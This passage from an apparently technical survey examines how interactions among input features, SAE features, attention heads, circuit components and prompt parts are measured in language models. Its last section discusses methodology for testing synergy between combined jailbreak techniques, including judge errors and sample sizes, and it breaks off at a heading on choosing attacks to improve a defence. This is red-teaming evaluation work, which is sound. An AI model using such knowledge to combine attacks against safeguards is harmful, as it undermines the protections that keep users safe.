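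Some overlap would also occur by chance. If two models each had 80 large terms picked at random from the 2,046 possible ones, about three would match, and more would match if the large terms in both models tended to involve small groups. The models at the lower end of the range may therefore share no more terms than chance would produce. Choosing a token that both models ranked highly probably increases agreement too, since some of the same words should raise its score in both. The study shows that advanced models respond to masked prompts in fairly similar ways, but with 40 prompts and no random comparison, it is only preliminary evidence of anything more.

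### Small changes to the prompt

If interactions are a model's inference patterns, they should survive changes to a prompt that don't alter its meaning. Qin and colleagues tested this with 50 open models on multiple-choice questions from the ARC and MMLU benchmarks. They put each question into five templates that differed only in details such as capitalization and separators. The features were the words of the question and the options, and v was the log-odds of the correct answer.

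In one question, the model must pick which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template lowered the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" only from 0.62 to 0.61. But the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, and the model switched from the right answer to a wrong one.

When changing the template changed the model's answer, about half of the large interactions reversed sign. Another 42.6% to 47.4% kept their sign but more than doubled or shrank to less than half their size, and only 2.7% to 6.8% were stable. Even when the answer stayed the same, most interactions changed in one of these ways.

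Qin and colleagues also scored each model by the average difference between an interaction's values under two templates, divided by the average of their absolute sizes. The score is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if every interaction reverses sign. It ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even the most stable model's interactions changed a lot, since a score of 1.27 corresponds to a change in size by a factor of about 4.5 for an interaction that keeps its sign.

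Scores were lower for instruction-tuned models than for base models, for larger models than for smaller ones, and for models given worked examples than for those without. They were also lower for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, than for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some. Models with lower scores also tended to give more consistent answers. This supports the claim that the score measures something real about the models.

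Qin and colleagues conclude that models have an instability that their answers don't reveal. Another explanation is that the extraction magnifies small changes in the outputs. If changing the template shifts every output by a small independent amount, a Möbius coefficient for one feature shifts by about 1.4 times that amount, and one for six features by about 8 times. The study found that interactions among more features were less stable, as expected under either explanation. The choice of AND–OR split could add instability, since the optimiser can reach different descriptions from nearly identical outputs, as in the majority vote.

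An experimenter could separate the two explanations by adding random changes of the same size to the outputs from one template and repeating the extraction. If the interactions then change as much as they do between templates, the instability comes from the method. Qin and colleagues showed instead that the ranking of models hardly depends on the threshold for counting an interaction as large, with an average rank correlation of 0.99 across 16 thresholds. This is useful, but it doesn't address the magnification.

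Either explanation is a problem for the strongest version of Zhang's claim. If the extraction is unstable, its terms do not reliably describe what the model does. If it is accurate, capitalising a word can replace most of a model's inference patterns without changing its answer, so those patterns are not settled knowledge in the way a learned phrase would be.

### Masked text and reference values

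Every interaction described so far was measured on inputs with parts missing, which may be unlike anything in the training data. For images, Qin and colleagues note that replacing a patch with zeros or an average colour creates artificial black or grey areas, while blurring it leaves the coarse detail in place. For text, they replace each hidden word with a mask marker and say that this avoids such artefacts. That seems too optimistic, because models like Llama and Qwen learn to predict the next word rather than fill in gaps, so they may respond to the marker itself.

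Defenders can reply that networks should cope with incomplete inputs, since real images often show partly hidden objects. Ren and colleagues build this expectation into their conditions, and the steady rise in average output suggests that the models they tested degrade gradually. But the average can rise smoothly even when outputs on particular subsets are erratic, and those outputs determine an individual interaction.

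Even when a function is fully understood, the reference value can determine what kind of interaction appears. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) constructs a set of functions with a supposedly correct reference value for each feature. One function contains a term that is about −0.88 when three features are all 0, and between −0.12 and 0 when any of them is 1. The paper gives 1 as the correct reference for these features, which makes the term an AND of three zeros. With 0 as the reference, the same term is an OR of three ones. Both descriptions are accurate. Ren and colleagues mention that their group has also used sparsity to choose reference values, so sparsity can result partly from that choice as well as from the AND–OR split.

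### Sampled outputs

The studies above read probabilities directly from the model. Many experimenters can only sample answers, so their v(S) changes from one run to the next. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines how this affects Shapley values. If each calculation draws a new answer for the same subset, terms that should cancel no longer do, and the scores need not add up to the total effect. Storing one answer per subset and reusing it restores the Shapley axioms, but the paper notes that this can also make the model look less random than it is.

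Storing answers makes the arithmetic consistent without making the scores more accurate. Suppose a model succeeds in half of its attempts whatever features are present, so no features interact. If an experimenter stores one success or failure for each of the four subsets of a pair, the calculated interaction will be nonzero 62.5% of the time. Naudot and colleagues note that a feature is guaranteed a score of zero only if the stored outputs show no effect from it, and random outputs will rarely show an effect of exactly zero.

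Averaging repeated samples reduces the noise. In this example, the standard error of the interaction is 1 divided by the square root of the number of samples per subset, so reducing it to 0.1 takes 100 samples for each of the four subsets, or 400 runs for a single pair.

### Tests with known rules

The most direct way to test an extraction method is to apply it to a network whose rule is already known. Jumelet and Zuidema did this in their bracket experiment and also with a network trained on a simpler language, in which a string was valid if and only if its first two symbols matched. The network classified every string correctly, so it had to be using the interaction between the first two symbols.

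The next table gives the ranking scores that Jumelet and Zuidema report for both languages. A score of 1 is perfect, and about 0.5 is chance. The scores depend heavily on what replaced the missing symbols.

| Method | Matching symbols: zeros | Matching symbols: valid strings | Matching symbols: invalid strings | Brackets: zeros | Brackets: other bracket type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing both features together | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
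| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.84 |

No method reliably found even the two-symbol rule when the replacements were zeros, but both Shapley indices found it every time when the replacements came from real strings. Archipelago ranked the correct pair first with invalid strings but worse than chance with valid ones, although the network and its rule were the same. Plain second derivatives, which need no replacement, scored 0.93 on matching symbols but only 0.41 on brackets.

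These results show that interaction methods can recover a rule a network uses, but only with a suitable replacement. The best replacement for brackets was specific to that language and has no obvious equivalent in English.

In the bracket test, averaging over strings consistent with the remaining brackets gave the two Shapley indices scores of 0.99. In theory, this averaging can reveal correlations in the data that the network ignores. Matching brackets are correlated in the data and also matter to the network, so the test can't show which of the two a method has detected. A better test would include symbols that always occur together but don't affect whether a string is valid.

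It is also unclear whether success on small languages carries over to large models. In Jumelet and Zuidema's comparison of RoBERTa with English grammar, the best score, 0.76, came from removing both words together, which measures their joint effect rather than their interaction. Nobody knows exactly which grammatical relations RoBERTa uses, so a low score could mean that the method failed or that the model relies on something else. Jumelet and Zuidema call this the Attribution Generalisation problem and do not resolve it.

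This uncertainty affects how to interpret surprising interactions. Lou, Chen and colleagues report that language models use many incorrect interactions even when their final answers look reasonable. This could be an important flaw in the models, or it could be a product of masking, the AND–OR split or noise. The strangeness of an interaction doesn't help to decide between these explanations.

### Checks for a reported interaction

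The first check is to look at the raw outputs for the group. An interaction that is clear in them doesn't depend on an AND–OR split or a choice of index. If the outputs come from sampling, each one needs enough repetitions that the interaction's standard error is several times smaller than the interaction itself. These should be new samples, not the ones used in the search.

An interaction should also appear when the features are removed in a different way. At least one removal method should use natural replacements, as in the trolley example, where swapping four words for synonyms left a fluent prompt. If an interaction appears with a mask marker but disappears with ordinary words, it probably comes from the model's response to the marker.

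For AND–OR terms, the experimenter can repeat the extraction from several starting points, with small random changes to the outputs, and keep only the terms that recur. Running the same extraction on a network with random weights shows how many large terms the method finds when the network has learned nothing. The surrogate should also predict outputs on subsets left out of the fit, and predict them better than a surrogate with only single features.

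A stronger test is to predict the result of a new edit before making it. If two words interact in one prompt, the experimenter can predict how the output should change when they appear together in other prompts. The experimenter can then compare the result with the results of editing randomly chosen pairs that have similar individual effects. Agreement with human labels, such as the HotpotQA annotations, is a weaker test because the model may not use the same information a person would.

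An interaction that passes all these checks reliably describes how the model responds to its input. To show that the model has a mechanism for the combination of features, the experimenter also has to find internal components that respond to the combination, and check that ablating them removes the interaction but leaves each feature's individual effect in place.

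## Interactions among internal features and components

An SAE writes an activation as a sum of features, so removing two features changes the activation by the sum of their separate changes. But their effects on the model's output may not add, because the later layers are nonlinear. For example, if two features each add 1 to the input of a later unit that outputs ReLU(input − 1), the unit outputs 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, which is the AND rule. Normalisation also makes features interact. It divides an activation by its overall size, so removing one feature makes the others count for more.

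If everything after the SAE's layer were linear over the activations tested, the features' effects on the output would add exactly. Experiments are needed to determine how far real models depart from this.

### How nearly SAE features add

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured the departure in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, they selected the 16 most active SAE features at one layer and one token position. They subtracted the contributions of some of the 16, left the rest of the activation unchanged (including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct), and ran the remaining layers. The value function was usually the difference between two logits, such as those for the right and wrong forms of a verb. Sixteen features have 65,536 subsets, so they ran a random 384 per prompt, fitted surrogates to 256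 of them, and tested the surrogates' predictions on the other 128.

The SAE additivity residual is the share of the output's variance that the best surrogate of a given order can't explain, or 1 − R². When all subsets are equally likely, the first-order residual is the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients of all groups with at least two features, divided by the variance of v. It ranges from 0, if the features' effects add perfectly, to 1, if single features explain none of the variance.

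Across the three models and six tasks, the median first-order residual ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so a surrogate with one score per feature explained about 92% to 98% of the variance on a typical prompt. In every model, the residual was higher for recalling a fact than for copying a name or making a verb agree with its subject.

Adding a term for each pair improved the predictions in all 18 combinations of model and task. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs rose from 0.978 to 0.996. The subset that the surrogate ranked highest fell short of the highest actual output by an average of 0.5% of the range of outputs, down from 2.7% without the pair terms. Replacing the 120 pair terms with 120 randomly chosen three-way terms gave worse rankings in every combination, so the gain didn't come merely from having more terms.

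These results probably understate how much pairs explain. Ma and colleagues fitted the pair surrogate's 137 coefficients to only 256 outputs. In an ordinary regression of this size, estimation error would roughly double the squared error on new data. Ma and colleagues treat the ranking results as more reliable than the exact size of the second-order residual.

The residual also limits ranking mistakes. If a surrogate puts two subsets in the wrong order, its errors on them must differ by at least the true gap between their outputs. Ma and colleagues use this to prove that a surrogate with a residual of 5% can misorder at most 5% of pairs of subsets, with pairs weighted by the square of their gap.

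Two further tests support the idea that the later layers cause the interactions. Halving the size of each removed contribution lowered the residual in eight of nine cases, as expected if the model's response is nearly linear for small changes but not for larger ones. The residual was also lower at a late layer, where fewer nonlinear steps remain, than at an early one in eight of nine comparisons. For name copying in Mistral-7B, it fell from 0.177 at layer 8 to 0.020 at layer 24. The exception was name copying in Llama-3.1 8B, where it rose from 0.200 to 0.256.

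### Comparison with rotated coordinates

A low residual could mean that SAE features are good units for describing the model, or only that the later layers respond almost linearly to any change of this size. To separate these explanations, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 SAE contributions with 16 random mixtures of them. They used rotations that kept the total contribution the same, so keeping all 16 mixtures still gave the original activation, and removing all 16 had the same effect as removing all 16 original contributions.

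The SAE features had a lower median residual than the mixtures in all 18 combinations. For verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median was 0.0218 for the SAE features and 0.1196 for the mixtures. The gap was sometimes tiny, and for number comparison in Mistral-7B the medians were 0.0646 and 0.0656.

This is good evidence that the choice of units matters, but the comparison favours SAE features in one respect. Keeping some of the mixtures multiplies the strength of each SAE feature by a number that averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5, rather than keeping or removing the feature whole. About a third of these multipliers should fall below 0 or above 1, so the rotated test reverses some features and amplifies others, which may push the model into a more nonlinear range. Because it uses partial strengths, the rotated test also counts any curvature in the response to a single feature as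 interaction. That curvature can't appear when the feature is either fully present or fully absent. A comparison that kept every SAE feature between zero and its natural strength would be fairer.

Reconstruction accuracy, the usual measure of an SAE's quality, doesn't show how well its features add. In six SAEs trained for the same layer of a smaller model, reconstruction error had almost no correlation with mistakes in predicting whether a subset would raise or lower the output. The additivity residual correlated with these mistakes at 0.27 to 0.43, but some correlation was likely in any case because both were computed from the same surrogate and test subsets.

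### Steering with several features at once

Steering adds feature directions to a model's activations instead of removing existing features. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each for a different layer, and tested 1,024 of their combinations. The value function was accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering 14 subjects.

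Addition worked much less well here. The first-order residual was 0.642, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.587. Pair terms reduced the residual to 0.389 and raised the correlation to 0.779. The residual also tended to grow with the number of directions, from 0.26 for six to 0.79 for twenty. These estimates are noisy, since a smaller sample of combinations gave 0.78 for sixteen directions instead of 0.64. But pair terms lowered the rank correlation in four of the 14 subjects, including law, where it fell from 0.51 to 0.42.

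Adding the separate effects of features therefore often approximates their combined effect well when the features are already active in a prompt, but poorly for this set of steering directions. These tests don't show that steering itself causes the difference, because the steering test also used different features, spread its changes over 16 layers, and measured accuracy instead of logits. Accuracy changes only when a different option gets the highest logit, so even additive changes in the logits can produce interactions in accuracy. Measuring logits in the steering test would show how much of the residual comes from this threshold. Until then, it is safer to test a combination of steering directions directly than to predict its effect from the separate results.

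### French features that cover for each other

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, found SAE features active mainly on text in one language. They removed the two most French-specific features from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and measured the rise in the model's prediction loss. In some layers, removing both features raised the loss on French text by more than the sum of the increases from removing each one alone. On Spanish and Japanese text, the effects were roughly additive. The Japanese result is weak evidence that the interaction is specific to French, because the effects on Japanese were close to zero and so were bound to look additive.

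Deng and colleagues call the two features synergistic, but by the definition used for ablation elsewhere, their interaction is negative, which suggests redundancy. Suppose removing either feature raises the loss by 1 and removing both raises it by 4. If v is the negative of the loss, measured from the intact model, then v(AB) = 0, v(A) = v(B) = −1 and v(none) = −4. The interaction is 0 + 1 + 1 − 4 = −2. Adding one feature when both are absent improves v by 3, and then adding the other improves it by only 1. Removing both does more damage than the two separate removals combined because either feature can partly replace the other.

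### Interaction terms inside the autoencoder

An ordinary SAE has no way to represent a combination except as a sum of its features or as a new feature of its own. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, give the example of "Starbucks", which an ordinary SAE can't build from "star" and "coffee" without confusing it with any text that mentions stars and coffee. PolySAE adds products of features to the reconstruction:

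activation ≈ bias + Σ zᵢaᵢ + λ₂ Σ zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ zᵢzⱼzₖcᵢⱼₖ,

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i, and the vectors a, b and c give the directions for single features, pairs and triples. The learned numbers λ₂ and λ₃ set how much the products count, and setting both to zero gives an ordinary SAE. With 16,384 features there are about 134 million pairs, so PolySAE doesn't learn a separate vector for each. It builds them all from a small number of shared patterns, typically 64.

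Koromilas and colleagues trained PolySAE on four models with up to about 2 billion parameters, using three kinds of SAE. They then used the strength of a single feature to classify texts, for example by language or product category. The average F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, was about 8 points higher with PolySAE, but reconstruction error fell in only three of the 12 comparisons. The product terms seem to make the single features cleaner, but these results don't show that activations contain products of features that an ordinary SAE can't capture.

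The size of a pair term learned by PolySAE correlated only weakly (0.06) with how often the two features occurred together. Koromilas and colleagues compare this with a correlation of 0.82 for the covariance of feature strengths in an ordinary SAE. The comparison is uneven because covariance already measures how features vary together in the data, while the pair terms come from the decoder's weights. Still, the low correlation suggests that PolySAE learned something other than how often features occur together. GPT-4o mini rated 70,000 of the stronger pairs and gave 12% of them a score above 0.9 for matching a concept composed of the two parts.

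A steering test also favoured PolySAE. Adding its directions for "Canada" and "oil" made GPT-2 write about the Keystone XL pipeline, while adding those from an ordinary SAE made it write about the Trans Mountain pipeline. PolySAE raised the rank of the intended word more than the ordinary SAE did for 21 of 27 concepts. But Koromilas and colleagues added the sum of the two single-feature directions, without the learned pair term. The test therefore shows that PolySAE's single features are useful for steering, but it does not test the interaction directions.

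PolySAE's products describe how features combine to form an activation, whereas the additivity residual describes how the rest of the model responds to that activation. Features that simply add together in the activation can still interact in their effects on the output.

### Attention as a sum over pairs of features

Attention is one place where a language model multiplies features by design. To decide how much information to take from an earlier token, an attention head compares a query, computed at the current token, with a key, computed at the earlier one. The result is an attention score. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, a study from Anthropic, use SAEs to write both activations as sums of features. Multiplying out the comparison gives

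score = Σ (strength of query feature i) × (strength of key feature j) × wᵢⱼ + remaining terms,

where wᵢⱼ depends on the head's weights and the two feature directions, and the remaining terms involve biases and reconstruction errors. Each product is a pairwise interaction that disappears if either feature is absent. No search over subsets is necessary, because the interactions can be read from the weights and activations.

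Kamath and colleagues applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one prompt, a narrator loves visiting Aunt Sally, and the model has to supply the name after a second "Aunt". Features for the names of aunts and uncles were important in the heads that copied "Sally". When the researchers removed these features from the key side, the model stopped copying and predicted generic aunts' names. With "Aunt Mary Sue" in place of "Aunt Sally", two pairs of features contributed to the score. A "Mary" feature matched a feature for the token after "Mary", and the aunt-or-uncle features matched each other. Combinations across the two pairs contributed little.

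Kamath and colleagues also studied how a model answers whether a banana is yellow. They expected it to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of this. Instead, some heads attended to "banana" when the stated colour fitted, and others did so when it didn't. Pairing banana with yellow raised the attention scores of the first set and lowered those of the second, while pairing it with red did the reverse. Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, from incorrect ones.

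The formula gives the attention score exactly, apart from adjustments for normalisation and for how some models encode position. It doesn't fully explain where the head attends, because attention to one token also depends on the scores of the others. A head may attend to one token mainly because its score for another is low, and finding such cases still takes manual inspection. The interventions are therefore better evidence that a pair matters to the answer, but they cover only a handful of prompts.

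### Interactions between attention heads

Whole attention heads can also interact. Butler and colleagues used ProxySPEX to study them in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. They took three layers (96 heads) at a time and ran the model on 5,000 random subsets of those heads. The value function was accuracy on 120 multiple-choice history questions.

In layers 1 to 3, the heads contributed almost independently. Interactions accounted for much more of the variation in layers 30 to 32, and most were between heads in the same layer. The surrogate was also useful for choosing which heads to remove. On 111 new questions, models pruned with ProxySPEX were more accurate than models pruned with a surrogate that had only single-head terms, or with the best of 5,000 random choices. Butler and colleagues note in their later summary that pruning could improve on the intact model. But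 with 111 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of 4 to 5 percentage points, and the test covers only one subject.

Part of the interaction within layers may come from the ablation method. After setting some heads to zero, Butler and colleagues scaled up the remaining heads in that layer to compensate. If 16 of the 32 heads remained, each counted double, and removing one more raised the others by about 7%. The effect of a head therefore depended on how many others in its layer were present, even if the heads did not otherwise interact. The scaling can't easily explain the trend with depth, because it was the same in every layer, but it could explain why heads in the same layer seemed to interact more than heads in different layers. Repeating the analysis without the scaling would show whether it does.

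The trend with depth appears to conflict with the one for SAE features, whose effects were usually closer to additive in later layers. However, Ma and colleagues changed one token position at one layer and usually measured logits, while Butler and colleagues removed heads at every position in three layers and measured accuracy. There is no reason to expect one rule about depth to cover both studies.

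### Removing a part and restoring it

A circuit is a set of components and connections that carries out a particular task in a network. To find one, researchers usually run the model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted version with a different answer. They can then replace one component's activation in the normal run with its corrupted value, or restore one component's normal activation in the corrupted run. These two tests often identify different components.

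Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, explain the difference with three arrangements they call AND, OR and ADDER gates. The table shows each gate for a circuit with two parts, A and B, where v is 0 if both have their corrupted values.

| Arrangement | v(A) | v(B) | v(AB) | Loss from removing A from the working run | Gain from restoring A to the broken run | Interaction |
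|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Additive | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the AND circuit, removing A stops the output, so A looks essential. Restoring A to the broken run does nothing because B is still missing, so A looks irrelevant. The results are reversed in the OR circuit, because B still produces the output when A is removed, and restoring A alone is enough to bring the output back. The two tests give the same result only in the additive circuit.

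In a circuit with two parts, the disagreement measures their interaction, which equals the loss from removing A minus the gain from restoring it. In a larger circuit, the same subtraction gives the sum of A's interactions with all groups of the other parts, with the broken run as the baseline. Positive and negative interactions can cancel in this sum.

Most methods for finding circuits remove parts from a working run, so they tend to miss OR arrangements, in which either of two connections, A or B, is enough. A method that scores each connection with all the others intact detects neither. A method that deletes connections one after another keeps only the one it tests second. If it tests A first, removing A has no effect, so the method deletes A permanently and B becomes essential. This dependence on order helps to explain why repeated searches can return different circuits for the same task.

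Chen and colleagues ran both kinds of test on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They labelled a connection AND if only the removal test found it, OR if only the restoration test did, and additive if both did. One task was to complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The AND connections usually combined input from parts with different functions. For example, heads that continue a repeated pattern needed input both from heads that detect repeated words and from heads that track the previous word. The OR connections nearly always came from parts with the same function, which suggests that these parts back each other up. The additive connections contributed most to the output.

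The labels are less reliable than the general pattern. They depend on cut-offs for what counts as an effect, and Chen and colleagues had to match the sizes of the two circuits to avoid mislabelling many additive connections. The proportions of the three types also varied with the search method, so they partly reflect the method as well as the model. The claim that AND, OR and addition can represent any circuit is too strong. When contributions are positive, adding a part can't lower the output under any of the three, but some parts of real networks do lower it.

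### Components that compensate for a loss

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that ablating one attention layer could make another layer compensate, an effect usually called self-repair. This was surprising because it occurred even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so encourages it to develop backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) removed attention heads one at a time in several models and found self-repair for many of those in later layers, though it was imperfect.

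Self-repair can make both a main component and its backup look unimportant. Removing the main component does little damage because the backup compensates, and the backup does little while the main component works. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures this in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. Three heads normally help to write the correct name. Removing all three changes the logit difference between the right and wrong names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

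Gong and colleagues also prove that no score based only on a component's activation, derivative and single ablation in the intact model can reliably find such backups. Suppose, for example, that a backup outputs ReLU(1 − 2a), where a is 1 while the main component works and 0 after its removal. In the intact model, the backup's output and derivative are both zero and ablating it does nothing, just as with a component that never does anything. Only removing the main component reveals the difference, because the backup's output then rises to 1.

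CoAx measures the effect of ablating each head, first with the three main heads present and then with them removed, and ranks heads by how much this effect grows when the main heads are removed. The change in a head's effect on the logits is the sum of all its interactions with the removed heads. With three removed heads there are seven such interactions, and CoAx measures only their total.

CoAx scored 0.94 at ranking the eight known backups above the other heads, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best score from the intact model was 0.67. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave only 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing. This test somewhat favours CoAx, since researchers identified the backups by a similar procedure. A stronger result is that holding the selected heads at their normal outputs after the main heads were removed sharply reduced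 the model's preference for the right name. Much of the repair therefore required these heads to change their outputs.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that a compensating component opposes the main one all along, rather than switching on as a backup, and that ablating the main component removes this opposition. Suppose the main component adds 3 to the output, and a later component reads this signal and subtracts a third of it, leaving 2. Removing the main component removes both the 3 it added and the 1 that the later component subtracted, so the output falls by only 2. One unit of damage seems to have been repaired, although no new component has started working.

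To test this, they varied the main signal gradually instead of deleting it. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. A dose of 1 left these neurons unchanged, a dose of 0 set them midway between their values for the true and false versions of a statement, and a dose of −1 gave them the value from the opposite version. The contribution of a later component should then follow

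contribution = own + γ × dose,

where "own" is the contribution at dose 0. The slope γ is the change in the component's contribution when the main signal goes from neutral to normal, so it acts as a pairwise interaction. If a backup switched on only below some level of the signal, the graph would be flat and then bend.

The graphs were close to straight lines. Of 81 later components that the main neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 with a median error of 9% of each component's range. This is good evidence for gradual responses on this task, though it doesn't rule out a gentle curve. The proportions may not hold elsewhere, because Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 components for promoting or suppressing words related to truth.

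Standard ablation, which sets a neuron to zero or to its average over a dataset, corresponds to a different dose on each prompt. Two experimenters who both say they removed a component may have removed different amounts of its signal, and one may even have reversed it.

In simple cases, the four outputs distinguish redundancy from suppression. A purely redundant backup produces the full output alone. The suppressing component in the example produces nothing alone and lowers the main component's output from 3 to 2. Real components can mix the two. Several that Ahmad and colleagues studied opposed the right answer under normal conditions but supported it once the main signal had weakened or reversed far enough. Gong and colleagues compared only the presence and absence of the main heads, so their results fit either a sudden or a gradual response.

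The labels that Chen and colleagues use are also wrong for an opposing component. Removing it from the working run changes the output from 2 to 3, while restoring it to the broken run changes nothing. Because only the removal test detects it, it would be labeled as part of an AND arrangement, even though its interaction with the main component is −1 rather than +1. Recording whether each change raises or lowers the output avoids this mistake.

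Compensation complicates interventions too. Kamath and colleagues had to change roughly 3% to 10% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's heads to stop the model from copying "Sally", and they suspect that later heads were making up for the ones they changed. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

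## Combinations of prompt components and jailbreak techniques

The parts of a prompt can also serve as features, because an experimenter can include or omit each one. To find out whether two parts interact, experimenters usually do a factorial test, where they run the model with neither part, with each part alone, and with both.

### Five components of an agent's prompt

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) ran a full factorial test of five components of agent scaffolding, the extra instructions that help a language model work through a task in several steps. The components were planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection, in which the model evaluates its own progress. Liu tested all 32 combinations on 100 HotpotQA questions and scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how closely its words matched the correct answer.

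The table shows the results for tool use and reflection in two sizes of Llama 3.1, with the other three components absent.

| Model | Neither | Reflection | Tool use | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.284 | 0.212 | −0.075 |
| 70 billion parameters | 0.101 | 0.079 | 0.369 | 0.441 | +0.094 |

Reflection made tool use less effective in the smaller model and more effective in the larger one, but this reversal depends on which other components are present. Averaged over all eight combinations of those components, the interaction is only +0.003 in the smaller model and +0.011 in the larger one.

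The size of the effect is also uncertain. When Liu repeated the 8-billion-parameter test ten times, adding reflection to tool use lowered the score by an average of 0.040, compared with 0.072 in the original run. The larger model had only one run.

Liu says a component interferes whenever adding it lowers the score. Interference differs from a negative interaction because a component that always lowers the score by the same amount interferes in this sense without interacting with any other component. Planning came close to being such a component, with a Shapley value of −0.029 in the smaller model.

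Liu concludes that the components' effects are mostly additive. A surrogate with one score per component explained 91.6% of the variance in the smaller model, and adding pair terms worsened its predictions for unseen combinations. However, tool use alone accounts for 86% of the variance. The other four components add less than 6%, while interactions and random error make up the remaining 8%. The average effects of those four components are therefore a poor guide to which ones to add to a prompt that already includes tool use. The comparison also favored tool use, because its instructions included the command for submitting an answer.

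The best combination depended on the task. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the smaller model answered 22% correctly with tool use alone, 43% with tool use, structured reasoning and reflection, and 24% with all five components. Liu says that adding components to tool use one at a time would miss the best combination because each addition on its own lowers accuracy. But in the paper's own results, adding reflection raised accuracy from 22% to 33%, so this search would at least have found one improvement.

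Interference may matter less in more capable models. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, scored 0.396 on HotpotQA with tool use alone and 0.398 with all five components.

### What a claim of jailbreak synergy has to show

The same test applies to jailbreak techniques, with the attack success rate as v. Anyone claiming synergy should first state their standard for "no interaction", since the four standards described earlier can give different answers for the same results. In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) checked whether each of 132 ordered pairs of techniques beat the better of its two techniques used alone, which is a weaker standard than exceeding the sum of their effects. Only 5% to 14% of pairs beat the better technique, depending on the model, and no pair did so on all three of the older models tested.

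Both techniques must also still be present in the final prompt. If the second rewrites the text and erases the first, the experimenter is testing only one technique. Bugnot and colleagues used language models to check for this, and scored each pair only on requests where both techniques remained. For one model, the median pair had 134 such requests out of 520. Excluding the other requests can bias the comparison, because the techniques may remain more often on requests that are easier or harder than average. Measuring each technique alone on the same requests as the pair would remove this bias.

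Another complication is that text has an order and a set of features does not, so v(AB) can have two values. In a preliminary test by Liu, the best order of two harmless components scored 62% higher than the worst. A jailbreak experiment should therefore test both orders and report them separately. It should also control for length, since a prompt with two techniques is usually longer than a prompt with one. The simplest control is to add neutral text to the shorter prompts.

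The judge, usually another language model that labels each answer as compliant or not, can create a false interaction or shrink a real one. Suppose it mislabels 6% of compliant answers and 6% of noncompliant ones. The measured success rate is then 6% plus 0.88 times the true rate. The interaction adds two success rates and subtracts two others, so the 6% cancels and the measured interaction is 88% of the true one.

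Judge errors are more serious when their rate differs between conditions. If no attack succeeds, but the judge wrongly counts 12% of answers as successes when both techniques are present and 6% otherwise, the measured interaction is +6 percentage points. Such errors are plausible because combined techniques can produce strange or garbled answers. The judge used by Bugnot and colleagues agreed with human labels on 94% of answers in a separate dataset, but its accuracy may still have differed between conditions. Checking a sample of answers by hand from each of the four conditions would test this.

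### How many requests an interaction needs

Suppose an experimenter tests 520 independent requests in each condition, and the success rate is near 20% throughout. The standard error of one success rate is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 520), or about 1.75 percentage points. The effect of a single technique is the difference between two rates, so its standard error is √2 times as large, about 2.5 points. The interaction combines four rates, so its standard error is twice that of one rate, about 3.5 points.

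An estimated interaction would therefore have to be about 7 points from zero to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The true interaction would need to be about 10 points for there to be an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a 5-point interaction with the same reliability would take about 2,000 requests per condition, or 8,000 answers for one pair in one order.

Using the same requests in all four conditions can reduce the standard error. Some requests are easier than others, so results tend to be correlated across conditions. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of conditions, the standard error of the interaction falls from 3.5 to 2.5 points. To get this benefit, the experimenter has to calculate the interaction for each request and then average. Losing requests raises the standard error, to about 4.6 points if only 134 requests remain in the combined condition and the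 results are independent.

Testing many pairs also produces false positives, about seven in 132 tests at the 5% significance level, so an experimenter should retest the strongest pairs on new requests.

### Choosing attacks that improve a defence

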